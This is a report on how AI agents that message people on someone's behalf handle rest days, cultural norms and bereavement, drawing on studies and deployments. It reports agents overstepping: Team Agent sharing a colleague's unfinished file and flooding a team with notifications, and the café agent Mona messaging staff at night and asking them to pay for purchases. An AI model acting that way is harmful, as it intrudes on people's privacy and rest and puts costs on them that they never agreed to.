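Volkswagen didn't have to deal with agents that send repeated reminders. If a server holds an agent's message without telling the agent, the agent sees only that nobody has replied. It may then send three more reminders overnight, and all four arrive together in the morning. The server should tell the agent when it will deliver the message, and the agent should wait until then to start counting the time without a reply. The agent should also withdraw any waiting messages that are no longer needed.

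Daimler's holiday system, introduced a few years later, gave senders more information. Employees could choose to have incoming email deleted while they were on leave, and the system told each sender so and named somebody else to contact. People might find that reply abrupt, but an agent could use it at once. Deleting the email also spares employees a full inbox when they return, which delayed delivery doesn't.

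## Comparisons of norms across cultures

Laws on late messages and people's expectations about time differ between countries. An agent writing to someone in another country could use that person's culture to guess what they would mind, but this works only if people in that country largely agree and the agent's picture of the country is accurate.

The research on people covers both punctuality specifically and social norms in general. None of the surveys below included questions about weekly rest or work on holidays, and the tests of AI models are mostly about etiquette.

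### Punctuality

In the early 1990s, researchers measured the pace of life in large cities in 31 countries. They timed pedestrians walking 60 feet and postal clerks selling stamps, and checked the accuracy of bank clocks. Levine and Norenzayan report in *The Pace of Life in 31 Countries* that Switzerland had the fastest pace overall and Mexico the slowest, and that richer countries tended to be faster. Bank clocks were off by an average of 19 seconds in Switzerland and three and a half minutes in El Salvador.

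The three measures agreed only loosely, though. The United States ranked sixth for walking speed but 23rd for postal service and 20th for clock accuracy. Walking speed also doesn't measure how people feel when someone arrives late.

Researchers often distinguish clock time from event time. People on clock time start and end activities by the clock, as Noba's *Time and Culture* explains, while people on event time move on when they agree that the time feels right. *Too Late?* (van Eerde and Azar, 2020) tested this distinction by asking about 250 Dutch, South African and Pakistani people how many minutes late someone could be before it became inappropriate. The table shows their average answers.

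| Who arrives late | Dutch | South African | Pakistani |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student meeting a teacher | 9.5 | 9.5 | 14.7 |
| A teacher meeting a student | 8.6 | 10.0 | 15.6 |
| A government worker meeting an official | 9.7 | 11.2 | 19.4 |
| An official meeting a government worker | 9.6 | 12.7 | 26.4 |

By these averages, an agent that sends "Are you joining us?" to anyone who is 12 minutes late would be acting reasonably in Amsterdam but too soon in Lahore, especially if the latecomer were a senior official. Status also matters in Trinidad, where a boss may arrive late but subordinates have to be on time, according to Scientific American's *Clocking Cultures*.

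Answers varied widely within each country. A rough calculation from the averages and spreads suggests that a randomly chosen Dutch respondent would be more tolerant than a randomly chosen Pakistani one about a third of the time. Most respondents were young and well educated, and the researchers found them through personal networks.

The Pakistani respondents were stricter than the Dutch in at least one situation. Van Eerde and Azar asked both groups to imagine arriving exactly on time for a meeting that had already started, with some people still missing. Of the Pakistani respondents, 55% considered this late, compared with 22% of the Dutch.

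### Strictness of enforcement

Some societies punish breaches of norms more readily than others. Gelfand (2011), in *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*, calls a culture tight if it has many strong norms and little tolerance for breaking them, and loose if it has weaker norms and more tolerance. Between 2000 and 2003, 6,823 people in 33 nations rated statements about their own country, such as whether others strongly disapprove when someone behaves inappropriately. Tightness scores ran from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan, with the United States at 5.1, the United Kingdom at 6.9 and Malaysia at 11.8.

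An agent can't assume that punctuality matters most in the tightest countries. Pakistan had the highest tightness score of all and the Netherlands, at 3.3, had one of the lowest, yet the Dutch were much less forgiving of lateness. Two countries can't establish a pattern, but they are enough to show that a country's general strictness is a poor guide to any particular norm.

A national score is an even poorer guide to one person. In Gelfand's data, only about 13% of the variation in individual scores lay between countries. Guessing a person's score from their country's average, rather than the average for everyone, would therefore reduce the typical error by only about 7%. Some of the remaining variation is noise from a short questionnaire, but people describing the same country also often disagreed about how strict it was.

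Regions within a country also differ. Wilson and Calanchini (2026) list studies that found that tightness varied across the 50 American states, the 31 provinces of China and social groups. Levine and Norenzayan cite earlier research on 36 American cities, in which the pace of life was fastest in the northeast and slowest in the west.

Despite these differences, societies agree a good deal about norms. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 combinations of behaviour and situation, such as laughing in a library. They describe the variation between societies as relatively small, and people everywhere ranked the combinations in much the same order. Resting was one of the behaviours, but the situations were places and events, such as a workplace or a party, not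 days off.

Norms also change over time, as Eriksson and colleagues report for 22 societies over 20 years. People had become more accepting of crying in all 22, and less accepting of flirting and arguing in most. An agent that learned a country's norms from older text could be wrong even about what is typical there now.

### Film plots and stereotypes

Researchers often test what a model knows about a culture by giving it survey questions about values. Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, used stories instead, because a model may answer a survey one way and judge a real situation another way. The study had four steps:

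1. The researchers took 20 film plots from English Wikipedia for each of four countries: China, India, Iran and the United States.
2. People from each country read plots from that country and wrote rules of thumb, such as that it is immoral to carry on an affair while married.
3. GPT-4o wrote rules for the same plots, once with no mention of culture and once "as someone with" the relevant cultural background.
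4. Other people from each country rated the rules for accuracy, for how specific they were to the culture, and for whether they reinforced stereotypes.

GPT-4o's rules scored at least 3.8 out of 5 for accuracy in every country. They scored about the same as the human-written rules for India, Iran and the United States, but for China the human-written rules scored 0.2 points higher, a statistically significant difference. The human-written rules were also more specific to each culture. GPT-4o may have done well partly by writing rules that almost anyone would accept. A rule such as "Respect your colleagues' time" is accurate everywhere but doesn't help an agent decide whether to write to someone on a Friday.

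Naming the culture in the prompt did not significantly improve accuracy or specificity. Liu and colleagues suggest that the plots may already have revealed the country. Many raters lived in English-speaking countries, so they may have judged the customs of their home countries differently from people still living there.

Raters found GPT-4o's rules less stereotypical than the human ones. The researchers then collected 338 rules, most of which raters had judged highly stereotypical, and had GPT-4o predict how much a person from each country would agree with them.

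One rule was "It is bad to work all the time." Answering as a Chinese person, GPT-4o was most likely to disagree, although the Chinese raters had moderately agreed. When the prompt named no country, it strongly agreed. Liu and colleagues point out that many young people in China object to the "996" schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. They conclude that training had hidden the stereotypes instead of removing them.

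The paper discusses examples chosen because the answers looked stereotypical, so they can't show how often stereotypical answers occur. But an agent deciding whether a colleague in Shanghai would mind a message on Sunday faces almost the same question, and nobody would see the stereotype behind its decision.

The study also compared GPT-4o's answers when no country was named with its answers when asked to respond as a person from each country. The answers with no country named were closest to those it gave as an American and furthest from those it gave as a Chinese person. Both sets of answers came from GPT-4o rather than real people, so an exaggerated impersonation would widen the gap. Still, the result suggests that leaving culture out of a prompt does not make the answer neutral.

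### CASA and the gap between chat and action

Models often know a norm but break it while carrying out a task, as they did in the simulated scenes of *NormAct*. *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) gave an early sign of this across cultures. Its benchmark, CASA, covers 17 countries and tests agents on online shopping and on answering questions using a discussion forum.

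In some tests, the request itself breaks a norm. For example, a user wants to give a friend in China who has just had a baby a loudly ticking clock, though clocks are considered unlucky gifts there. The awareness rate is the share of such requests for which the model's response acknowledges the norm.

In other cases, the request is harmless but the web page contains unsuitable items or misleading comments. For example, the user wants a gift for the same friend, and the shop sells only ticking clocks. The violation rate is the share of cases in which the agent picks an unsuitable item or relies on misleading comments.

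The table shows awareness rates for the same models when they answered as an ordinary chatbot and when they acted as a web agent.

| Model | Shopping, chat | Shopping, agent | Forum, chat | Forum, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 8% | 57% | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 22% | 5% | 47% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% | 12% | 51% | 9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 9% | 41% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 3% | 53% | 1% |

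Violation rates for the GPT models ranged from 25% to 46% in shopping and from 15% to 57% on the forum.

Part of the gap probably comes from the format. A chatbot can add a warning to any answer, but the agent's prompt required an action, or the reply "N/A" if the task was impossible. The prompt also included two worked examples, neither involving a sensitive norm.

Qiu and colleagues replaced these with two sensitive examples and told the agent to explain itself if a request broke a norm. GPT-4's awareness as an agent rose to 32% in shopping and 53% on the forum, higher than its original chat scores. But its helpfulness on harmless shopping requests fell from 91% to 72%, and its violation rate rose in both tasks. The agent seems to have become better at objecting to requests but not at noticing a problem on the page.

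These models are now old, but the 2026 models in *NormAct* had much the same difficulty. That test didn't compare cultures, so it can't show whether agents still do better with American norms, as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did in CASA.

### Norms among people and norms for AI

CASA treats a norm as holding in a country. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, January 2026) divides norms more finely. The table applies its three main categories to late messages in Elin's office.

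| Category | What it covers | Late messages in Elin's office |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual frame | The culture, the situation and who is dealing with whom | Colleagues in Stockholm, after working hours |
| Norm specification | The behaviour, belief or language involved, and whether people express the norm as a command or a description | Sending work messages; "we don't write after six" |
| Mechanism of enforcement | Formal rules, informal pressure or both | Mostly disapproval |

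("Specification" here means the content of the norm, not the agent's instructions.)

Norms can depend on the situation as much as on the country. One norm in the data is that people in Chile may arrive slightly late to social gatherings but should be on time for business meetings. An agent that had learned only that Chileans are relaxed about time would wrongly treat arriving late to a business meeting as acceptable.

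For agents, the most useful way to divide norms is by who is dealing with whom. Some norms apply among people, such as how to behave in a restaurant, and a model needs to know them to give its user good advice. Others apply between a person and an AI system, such as how politely a chatbot should address its user. Some norms apply in both cases, but people may expect different things in each. Research that Cheng and colleagues cite suggests that people care less about reciprocity with an AI system than with another person, and may expect the AI system to be more deferential.

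An agent's email to Elin doesn't fit neatly into either case, because the agent sends a late message itself instead of just advising the manager about them, and Elin isn't its user. Cheng and colleagues expect the boundary to move as AI systems become able to do more. Until researchers have studied such messages directly, a developer should assume that the norm among colleagues applies to the agent too, but not that people want it to copy every human courtesy. For example, people may be irritated when software asks after their family, even if they would consider the same question polite from a colleague.

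The researchers turned each norm into 40 prompts, half of which named the country. They tested three chat models on these prompts in May and June 2025 and used language models to judge the replies. When the prompt didn't name the country, Gemini 2 Flash broke norms among people in 22% of cases, GPT-4o in 15% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 4%. Naming the country lowered Gemini's rate to 16%, left GPT-4o's unchanged and raised Claude's to 7%. It made almost no difference to how often the models broke norms between people and AI.

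All three models broke fewer norms for countries such as the United States and Sweden than for China or South Korea. The small differences may be noise, because the results come from a single run and nobody checked the judges' verdicts against human judgments. Still, these results and those from the film plots give developers little reason to expect that adding the recipient's country to a prompt will solve the problem.

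### The trouble with national defaults

Suppose the manager in London tells the agent on a Saturday to get sales figures from Wei, a colleague in Shanghai, by Wednesday. If the agent assumes that Chinese office workers expect weekend messages, it writes to him at once. Wei is at the park with his children and thinks the 996 schedule is a disgrace, but he gets a work message because of a stereotype about his country.

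Telling the agent to ignore culture doesn't help much, because it still has to choose a time. If it follows the habits of the place where its developers work and treats Saturday and Sunday as the weekend everywhere, it avoids Wei's weekend but writes to Noura in Riyadh on Friday, her day off.

Well-meant stereotypes can also do harm. An agent that assumes every Muslim colleague is away for Eid may leave one of them out of a client meeting she wanted to attend. The agent should use cultural knowledge to decide what to check or to offer an alternative date that is easy to accept, not to exclude someone or justify interrupting someone it would otherwise leave alone.

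An agent can still start from a cultural norm, as long as evidence about the person can outweigh it. Suppose two agents use different national defaults, so one starts with a 30% probability that Wei minds weekend messages and the other starts with 70%. Both then see an automatic reply that says he will answer on Monday. If people who mind weekend messages are 20 times as likely to send such a reply as people who don't, the agents' estimates rise to 90% and 98%. Both agents should now wait, despite their different defaults.

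### Asking, observing and stated preferences

An agent could ask Wei when he would rather not hear from it. It should ask during his working hours, and it should not ask about his religion or family. But a junior employee may feel obliged to tell the boss's agent that any time is fine, and this pressure may be greater in cultures that give more weight to status.

An agent can also misread a reply. Van Eerde and Azar point out that "Insha'Allah" (if Allah wills) can mean yes, no or anything in between. An agent that records it as a confirmed booking may follow up with someone who never agreed to come.

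Observing people avoids interrupting them with questions and can reveal habits that nobody thinks to mention. However, an employee may answer messages on Sundays only because his manager expects it. Messages that he starts himself are better evidence of his preferences, though he may be under pressure to send those too.

An agent can also act on a pattern, such as Daniel being offline from sunset every Friday, without recording why. A record of his religion could harm him if it leaked or if somebody used it for another purpose.

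Stated preferences, such as working hours in a profile or days marked "unavailable", are usually the best evidence if they are up to date and people feel free to be honest. They should override the national default and the agent's own observations. If Wei writes that he likes to deal with messages on Sunday evenings, the agent should believe him.

Many people never state their preferences, and personal preferences don't cover a group's norms, such as whether a junior employee may write directly to a director. For those norms, the agent has to watch how the group behaves or ask someone who knows it well.

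If Wei has stated no preference and the agent knows nothing about his habits, the agent should hold the message until Monday morning in Shanghai. Wei would still have until Wednesday to send the figures. If the manager needed them by Monday, the agent should first ask whether the deadline could move, because waiting would leave Wei very little time.

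## Bereavement: design research and recorded failures

Wei can state his working hours in advance, but Ruth could not have given an agent advance notice of her father's death. An agent has to hear about a bereavement from someone or infer it, often within days of the death, when a badly judged message is likely to hurt most.

The research and incidents in this section are about bereavement, but they involve social networks, advertising and chatbots, not agents that write to people on a principal's behalf. The agent tests described earlier don't vary whether the recipient is bereaved, and it is unclear whether anyone has run a test that does.

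### Thanatosensitive design

Massimi and Charise (2009), in *Dying, death, and mortality*, asked what happens to human-computer interaction when the human is no longer alive. They proposed the term "thanatosensitivity", from the Greek word for death, for research and design that actively takes account of mortality, dying and death. A thanatosensitive designer assumes from the start that some users will die and others will be in mourning.

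Massimi, in *Thanatosensitively designed technologies for bereavement support*, then made bereaved people the group to design for. Massimi and Baecker (2011), in *Dealing with death in design*, ran focus groups and consulted bereavement experts about technology for bereaved parents. By 2023 the field was large enough for Albers, Sadeghian and colleagues (2023), in *Dying, Death, and the Afterlife in Human-Computer Interaction*, to review 107 papers, which they grouped under digital remains, remembrance and coping. An agent chasing a signature doesn't fit well under any of these, because it has nothing to do with death until it happens to write to a mourner. (Simulations of dead people are a separate matter, which Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, cover in an audit of 93 memorial and related systems.)

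Interviews with bereaved people suggest some mistakes an agent could make. Odom, Harper and colleagues (2010), in *Passing On & Putting To Rest*, interviewed 11 people in south-east England and found that their relationships with the dead seemed to continue. One participant had put a dead man's phone in his coffin, next to his ear, and kept texting him, sometimes with the score when Arsenal won. An agent that deleted dead people's numbers to tidy up a contact list could end a practice like this without being asked.

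Gach (2020), in *How to Delete the Dead*, spoke to four people who had experienced the deletion of a loved one's Facebook profile. Three reported strong confusion, anger or sadness. In separate interviews, 15 people who had chosen deletion for their own profiles said they wanted to make things simple for their families. Four people is a tiny sample, but it is believable that a deletion meant to help a family can upset them. Gach also points out that such a process most affects the people with the least control over it. Ruth is in the same position, since she can't change any setting on the manager's agent.

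Odom and colleagues interviewed people one to six years after a bereavement, and none reported a strong religious affiliation. Their study therefore provides little evidence about the first week after a death or about religious duties.

### A year in review and a stillbirth

In December 2014, Facebook offered users an illustrated summary of their year. The web consultant Eric Meyer had avoided making one because his daughter Rebecca had died that year. Facebook put a preview in his feed anyway, with her picture, a party background and the words "here's what your year looked like!" Facebook kept showing him the preview with different backgrounds, as he describes in *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty* (Meyer, 2014).

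Facebook's Year in Review chose photos by how much response they had drawn, according to PBS's *Facebook's inability to be 'human' results in messy 'Year in Review'* (2014), and a photo of a child who has died can draw many responses. The selection failed because the designers used popularity as a proxy for happiness. Pinter et al. (2019), in a study of upsetting content about ex-partners, similarly note that people know not to suggest calling a dead friend, while algorithms often lack the context to avoid it.

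A commenter on Meyer's post proposed a filter that would skip a photo if a tenth of its comments contained words such as "sorry" or "condolences". Other readers' experiences suggest that this filter would have failed some users too. One reader's summary started in April or May and so left out a mother's death in February, and the reader felt as if Facebook were erasing the loss. Another was hurt to see her father's picture but posted the summary anyway because it was true.

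Meyer suggested showing no picture until the user had agreed to a preview, and letting anyone who declined choose between "later" and "never". This doesn't require Facebook to know who is grieving.

In 2018 the journalist Gillian Brockell asked for nearly the opposite. The first time she picked up her phone after her son's stillbirth, it was filled with advertisements for baby products. In an open letter, which Kindelan (2018) quotes in *Woman demands change from tech sites like Facebook, Instagram*, she argued that if companies could detect her pregnancy, they could also detect that her baby had died. She had searched for "baby not moving", gone silent for three days and then posted an announcement containing the word "stillborn".

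Advertising systems inferred that a woman was expecting a baby and kept showing her advertisements based on that inference after her baby was stillborn. According to BuzzFeed News' *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies*, she marked advertisements as not relevant, but this didn't help much. She also received emails about tracking her dead child's credit. A Facebook executive pointed out a setting for hiding topics. After she changed her settings, she saw an advertisement about adoption.

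An office agent could easily repeat this mistake. If it has noted that Ruth visits her father every other Friday, it may still keep those afternoons free and remind her to leave early after he dies.

### A condolence email and a bereavement fare

After a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University in February 2023, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed its students about the importance of taking care of each other. Small print at the bottom credited the text to ChatGPT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023). Two deans and a graduate student signed the email, and one of the deans later apologised.

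People decided to send this message, so it isn't an example of an agent acting badly. They broke an unwritten norm that people should put some thought into condolences. The text was also poor. The Week's *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to pen 'disgusting' email* reports that it named no university service students could contact for support. We can't tell from this case alone how much of the anger was about the message's source and how much was about its content.

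*Afterglow* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites research by Rubin and colleagues in which people rated the same AI-written reply as more supportive when they believed it came from a person. Leaving out the small print might therefore have made the Vanderbilt email more comforting, but only by deceiving the students.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerns a different kind of error, a chatbot's wrong answer about company policy. On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights at full price, applied for the reduced fare, and spent months corresponding with the airline, which refused.

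The British Columbia tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

The chatbot misstated a written rule, so the case doesn't show an AI system breaching an unwritten norm. Even a perfectly tactful agent could have made the same mistake. The case is still relevant to how carefully an agent should check facts for a mourner, who may have to book a flight within hours. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have had to check one part of the website against another.

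### Mourning periods and bereavement leave

Mourning periods and the duties that come with them differ a lot. Once an agent knows about a death, leaving the person alone for a fixed time would be the simplest rule, but it may not suit everyone.

| Tradition | Customary period | What it may involve |
|---|---|---|
| Judaism | Seven days from the burial (shiva), thirty days for most close relatives, about a year for a parent | Staying at home and not working for the first seven days, then gradually returning to ordinary life |
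| Islam | Three days for most relatives, four months and ten days for a widow | Receiving condolences; a widow traditionally also stays mostly at home |
| Hinduism | Often about thirteen days, depending on region and community | Family rites, which a son often leads |
| Chinese Buddhist practice | Often 49 days | Rites every seventh day |

The Quran sets the widow's waiting period, but many other mourning customs vary between families. Some mourning duties recur every year, and not all of them are solemn. Communications of the ACM describes Nepal's Gai Jatra, at which people remember those who died in the past year with dancing, singing and laughter.

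Bereavement leave is usually much shorter. Australian employees get two days when a close relative dies. The United States has no general federal right to bereavement leave, but employers commonly offer three to five days. British law gives two weeks to parents who lose a child, but someone in Ruth's position has a right only to a "reasonable" amount of unpaid time off. Policies also tend to list the relatives they cover, which can leave out the death of a close friend. Five of the 11 participants in Odom and colleagues' study had lost a close friend.

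An agent that resumed its reminders when Ruth's leave ended could therefore interrupt a mourning period that had weeks left. A table of customs wouldn't solve this. Suppose Ruth is Jewish, her father died on Tuesday and the funeral is on Friday. Shiva starts at the burial, so it ends the following Thursday morning. A seven-day timer started at his death would run out two days too early. A major Jewish festival can also end shiva early. And the agent shouldn't assume from Ruth's name that she keeps shiva.

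Grief doesn't follow a timetable either. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, describe a psychological model in which people alternate between confronting a loss and getting on with life. Under this model, Ruth might be glad to spend two hours on a contract on Monday and be unable to open her email on Tuesday. A long pause could take away work that helps her, while a short one would expose her to reminders on the bad days.

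Shi and DiFranzo found similar variety when they asked 20 people who had lost pets when they would want to start using a memorial app. Five would have started soon after the death, ten after one to three months, and the rest were unsure or doubtful. These answers give little support to a single date for everyone, though wanting a memorial isn't the same as wanting work email.

### From the first sign to a pause

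Ruth's own message or the manager's word gives an agent good evidence of a death, but an obituary with a matching surname is weak evidence because it may be about another family.

The agent needs more certainty for some actions than for others. In the earlier example, Ruth's silence and missing meetings raised the estimated probability of a death to about 0.07. Suppose a colleague then writes in the team chat, "Thinking of Ruth and her family this week." If such a message is 50 times as probable after a death as otherwise, the estimate rises to 0.80. This is well above the 0.02 threshold for holding a message, so the agent should hold its reminder.

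Offering condolences needs much stronger evidence. Suppose a condolence message from an agent does 5 units of good if Ruth's father has died and 50 units of harm if he is still alive. The agent should be at least 91% sure he has died before sending one. At 80%, it should hold the reminder, ask the manager and say nothing to Ruth about a death.

A pause has to cover more than the reminder, because other messages may be waiting in a queue and a calendar or payroll system may send its own. The agent should cancel the messages it controls, tell the manager about the others, and sort what remains by what would happen if Ruth didn't see it.

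| Waiting for Ruth | What the agent could do |
|---|---|
| The contract | Ask the manager whether someone else can sign |
| An invitation to a team lunch | Leave it in her calendar and send no reminder |
| A form she needs for paid leave | Ask the manager to fill it in or extend the deadline |
| News that her flight tonight is cancelled | Tell her at once, in one short message |

Rerouting can also do harm. If Ruth spent six months negotiating the contract, she may want to sign it herself and be upset if somebody else does. The manager, or a colleague who is already in touch with her, can offer her the choice and make clear that she needn't answer. Any handover should be temporary, so that she gets her work back when she returns.

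### Acknowledging the loss

The most relevant recent research on whether software should mention a loss is about pet loss. Shi and DiFranzo built Afterglow, an app where people could post memories of a dead pet and receive replies from other owners or from an AI character. They discussed two versions with 20 bereaved owners.

Participants valued small signs that someone had noticed. One said that posting and getting no response felt worse, and that even a small reply helped. But another said that seeing someone else miss their dog "helps more than a bot telling me it's okay". The researchers also staged a message in the pet's voice that absolved an owner of guilt over euthanasia. Participants wanted reassurance, but moral certainty from a machine felt hollow to them.

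Shi and DiFranzo propose giving other people the first chance to respond to a mourner. If nobody does, the mourner could ask the AI for one short acknowledgement. They haven't tested this arrangement. They also found that labeling the character as AI in the interface wasn't enough, because the sample replies that guided it included claims of having lived through a loss.

These findings may not apply to Ruth. People often dismiss grief for a pet, and one participant couldn't tell coworkers about still crying over a cat, so a small acknowledgement from anyone may matter more to a grieving pet owner. Ruth's colleagues already know about her loss and can write to her themselves, and she hasn't posted anything that invites a reply. Another limitation is that the evidence comes from guided discussions, all led by the researcher who developed the prototype.

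After a parent's death, the agent should probably leave condolences to people. It can tell the manager, who may want to write or call. If it has to contact Ruth, it can offer practical relief without claiming to feel anything: "You don't need to do anything about the contract. Elin is arranging another signature."

If Ruth herself tells the agent that her father has died, ignoring it would be cold. A brief "I'm sorry for your loss" is conventional enough to be safe in most English-speaking offices, as long as the agent then stops the reminders. It shouldn't add that he is in a better place or that time will heal, since it doesn't know what she believes or how she got on with him.

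### Resuming contact

Meyer's suggestion for the photo summary also works here. Someone who is in touch with Ruth can ask her once whether she wants work messages now, later, or only after she writes first, and the agent should follow her answer. If she doesn't answer, the agent should ask the manager, not Ruth, when her leave ends.

One email from Ruth on a Sunday night doesn't mean she is ready for everything else. The agent can answer that email and keep holding the rest. When she returns, it should drop requests that no longer matter and put the others in a single summary that starts with the few that need her. Otherwise, all the held reminders will reach her on her first morning back.

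She might want a quiet day on her father's birthday or the anniversary of his death, and the agent should be able to pause again without asking her to explain. An automatic condolence every year would be a poor substitute and could repeat Facebook's mistake, even if the design were kinder.

### Revealing a death by acting on it

To do what Brockell asked, companies would have had to infer from her searches, her silence and her friends' messages that her baby had died. That inference could have spared her the advertisements, but it would also have created a record of the stillbirth, which a company could use to sell her something else or expose in a leak.

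At work, even a considerate action can disclose a loss. Suppose an employee hasn't told anyone she is pregnant. An agent with access to her private calendar sees that her antenatal appointments have disappeared, infers a miscarriage and asks her manager to move her deadlines "in view of her loss". The manager learns about both the pregnancy and the miscarriage from that request.

Pausing reminders to a mourner can also reveal the bereavement. If Elin and Daniel keep getting reminders on a shared thread and Ruth suddenly doesn't, they may work out that something has happened. An agent might even receive news of a death before the mourner does. Ruth's brother, unable to reach her, might write to the team's shared inbox, and an agent that read his email and sent her condolences would be breaking the news to her.

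The agent can reduce these risks by acting only on what the people involved already know, and by giving no reason for a change. A substitute needs to hear only "Ruth is unavailable, could you sign instead?", and the same wording works equally well for illness or a holiday. The agent can also leave the cause out of its own record, which needs only an instruction to hold messages and the name of the person who can lift it.

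However, if the only sign of a death is in a private message, an agent that respects privacy may have to act as though it hadn't seen the message, and could still send the reminder. A general limit on reminders would protect people in that position. If the agent stopped after one unanswered follow-up to anybody and asked the manager what to do, Ruth would get at most two messages instead of four. The agent could follow this rule without knowing anything about her family, though she might still get a message on the morning of the funeral.

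## Agents observed in workplaces and in public

It is easy to tell an agent to stop after one unanswered reminder, but the agent then has to follow that rule while doing dozens of other jobs for people who aren't taking part in a test. Three deployments in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how agents behave under those conditions. One agent joined the chats and documents of teams at a large technology company, another manages a café in Stockholm, and a group of agents emailed strangers at Christmas.

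Only the café case is directly about rest and leave. The other two concern interruptions and unwanted contact in general, and none of the three involves a bereavement.

### Team Agent

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) is a study of Team Agent, an agent that had its own account, much like an employee's. It could read and write in team chats, shared documents and bug trackers. People could tag it when they wanted it to do something, but it could also act unprompted, for example by scheduling a meeting because a chat seemed to need one. More than 20 teams used it over five months, producing over 41,000 conversational turns, including more than 11,000 responses from the agent.

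In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of these teams, for 45 minutes on average. Eleven of the interviewees were software engineers. Some had used the agent for five months and others for only a week.

All the authors work at Google, and some of them developed the agent, so they have an interest in how it comes across. According to the paper, researchers who had no part in designing the agent joined after its deployment, chose the participants, ran and analysed the interviews, and decided how to frame the paper. The developers saw only the findings and anonymised quotes. They reviewed the finished paper and contributed to its technical description. The findings are unflattering enough to suggest that this separation worked, though the researchers and interviewees still shared an employer with the developers.

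### Interruptions that better timing wouldn't fix

One participant said the agent left a string of comments on shared documents, flagging passages as wrong or in need of updating. It often mistook successive versions of a document for contradictions. The next day, the team's developers found a large number of notifications, and many lost part of the morning dealing with them.

Holding messages until working hours would protect Elin's evening, but it would not have helped here, because the developers read the comments in the morning anyway. Even an agent with perfect timing has to decide whether a message is worth sending. Team Agent also tagged one team's vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, as if everyone connected to a project were responsible for fixing its bugs.

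The agent sometimes mistook a lively discussion for a conflict and offered to arrange a meeting. One participant pointed out that this created a social obligation, because someone then had to turn down a meeting with a colleague when neither of them had wanted to meet. An agent that proposes a call during Eid could cause the same awkwardness, even if the invitation is easy to decline.

Even the agent's emoji reactions could mislead people. In many team chats, a reaction means somebody has seen a request and is dealing with it. One participant said colleagues stopped responding to requests for help because they saw a reaction and assumed a person was handling the problem.

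Participants sometimes welcomed the same kind of intervention. One was glad when the agent suggested turning a long exchange into a meeting. Another approved when it asked two people dominating a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread. An agent can spot a long exchange by counting messages, but it can't tell from the count whether the people are stuck or enjoying themselves.

Qadri and colleagues conclude that the agent could measure how long people took to reply but couldn't work out what the delay meant. None of the breakdowns in the paper involves a message on somebody's day off, but the conclusion applies there too. Such an agent could measure exactly how long Ruth had been silent and might still send her a reminder.

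### Privacy, consent and correction

One participant had left an unfinished poster in a team folder. When a colleague asked in the chat how the poster was going, the agent posted a link to it. The agent had permission to open the file, but the participant didn't want anyone to see it yet.

The developers tried to protect private conversations with a fixed rule that kept whatever someone told the agent one-to-one out of the information it used in group chats. Some participants found that this made the agent less useful, because a good program manager acts on what people say in confidence without repeating it. The rule would also cause trouble if Ruth privately told the agent that her father had died. The agent couldn't reveal the news to the team, but it also couldn't use the news to leave her out of a reminder in the team chat.

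Consent was also a problem. Team members signed a consent form before the agent joined, and teams could list the people who had agreed to receive direct messages from it. One participant still complained that, as far as they remembered, nobody on the team had agreed to this. Perhaps the software worked as designed, but an administrator filled in the list without explaining it properly. An annual form for employees to block out their rest days could fail the same way if a manager filled it in for everyone.

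Another participant described telling the agent to stop responding so much. It agreed, but the participant had no idea where, or whether, it had stored the request, and so couldn't check whether it had learned anything. Similarly, models in SCENE often backed down after a rebuke without showing that they had learned the norm.

Some people responded by moving sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, into chats the agent couldn't see. This protected their privacy but also removed conversations from which the agent might have learned how the team behaves.

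Several participants wanted the agent to earn its freedom gradually, as a new employee does. One team gave it only low-stakes tasks within its own chat, where people could correct its mistakes. This approach suits errors that are common and easy to undo, such as creating a document nobody needs, but it is less useful for rare situations. An agent could work faultlessly for a year without anyone on the team losing a relative, and its record would be almost no evidence of how it would treat a bereaved colleague.

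### Mona, the café manager

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests agents with real money, gave an agent called Mona starting capital and the lease on a café in Stockholm. Mona runs on Google's Gemini and went live on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026). It applied for permits, found suppliers and hired two baristas after interviewing candidates by phone. It manages the baristas over Slack.

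One of them, Kajetan Grzelczak, told the news agency AFP that the pay was good, but that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for the café's purchases himself (AFP report in Nova News, *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*). He felt that it didn't respect his right to disconnect at all, though Sweden seems to have no statute creating such a right.

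In Farrant's Euronews report, *Would you take orders from a chatbot?*, Grzelczak sounds much happier. He calls Mona "surprisingly a good boss", says he can voice opinions and add his own items to the menu, and considers the job nicer than his previous café jobs. Both accounts can be true, since someone can enjoy working for a manager who welcomes his ideas and still wish it wouldn't write to him at night.

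Mona also disrupted a barista's rest without breaking any norm about messages. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, which summarises Andon Labs' own post about the first two weeks, reports that Mona missed its main wholesaler's ordering deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders through a grocery delivery service. One order arrived at five in the morning, so a barista had to come in on his day off. Software that held Mona's messages overnight wouldn't have prevented this.

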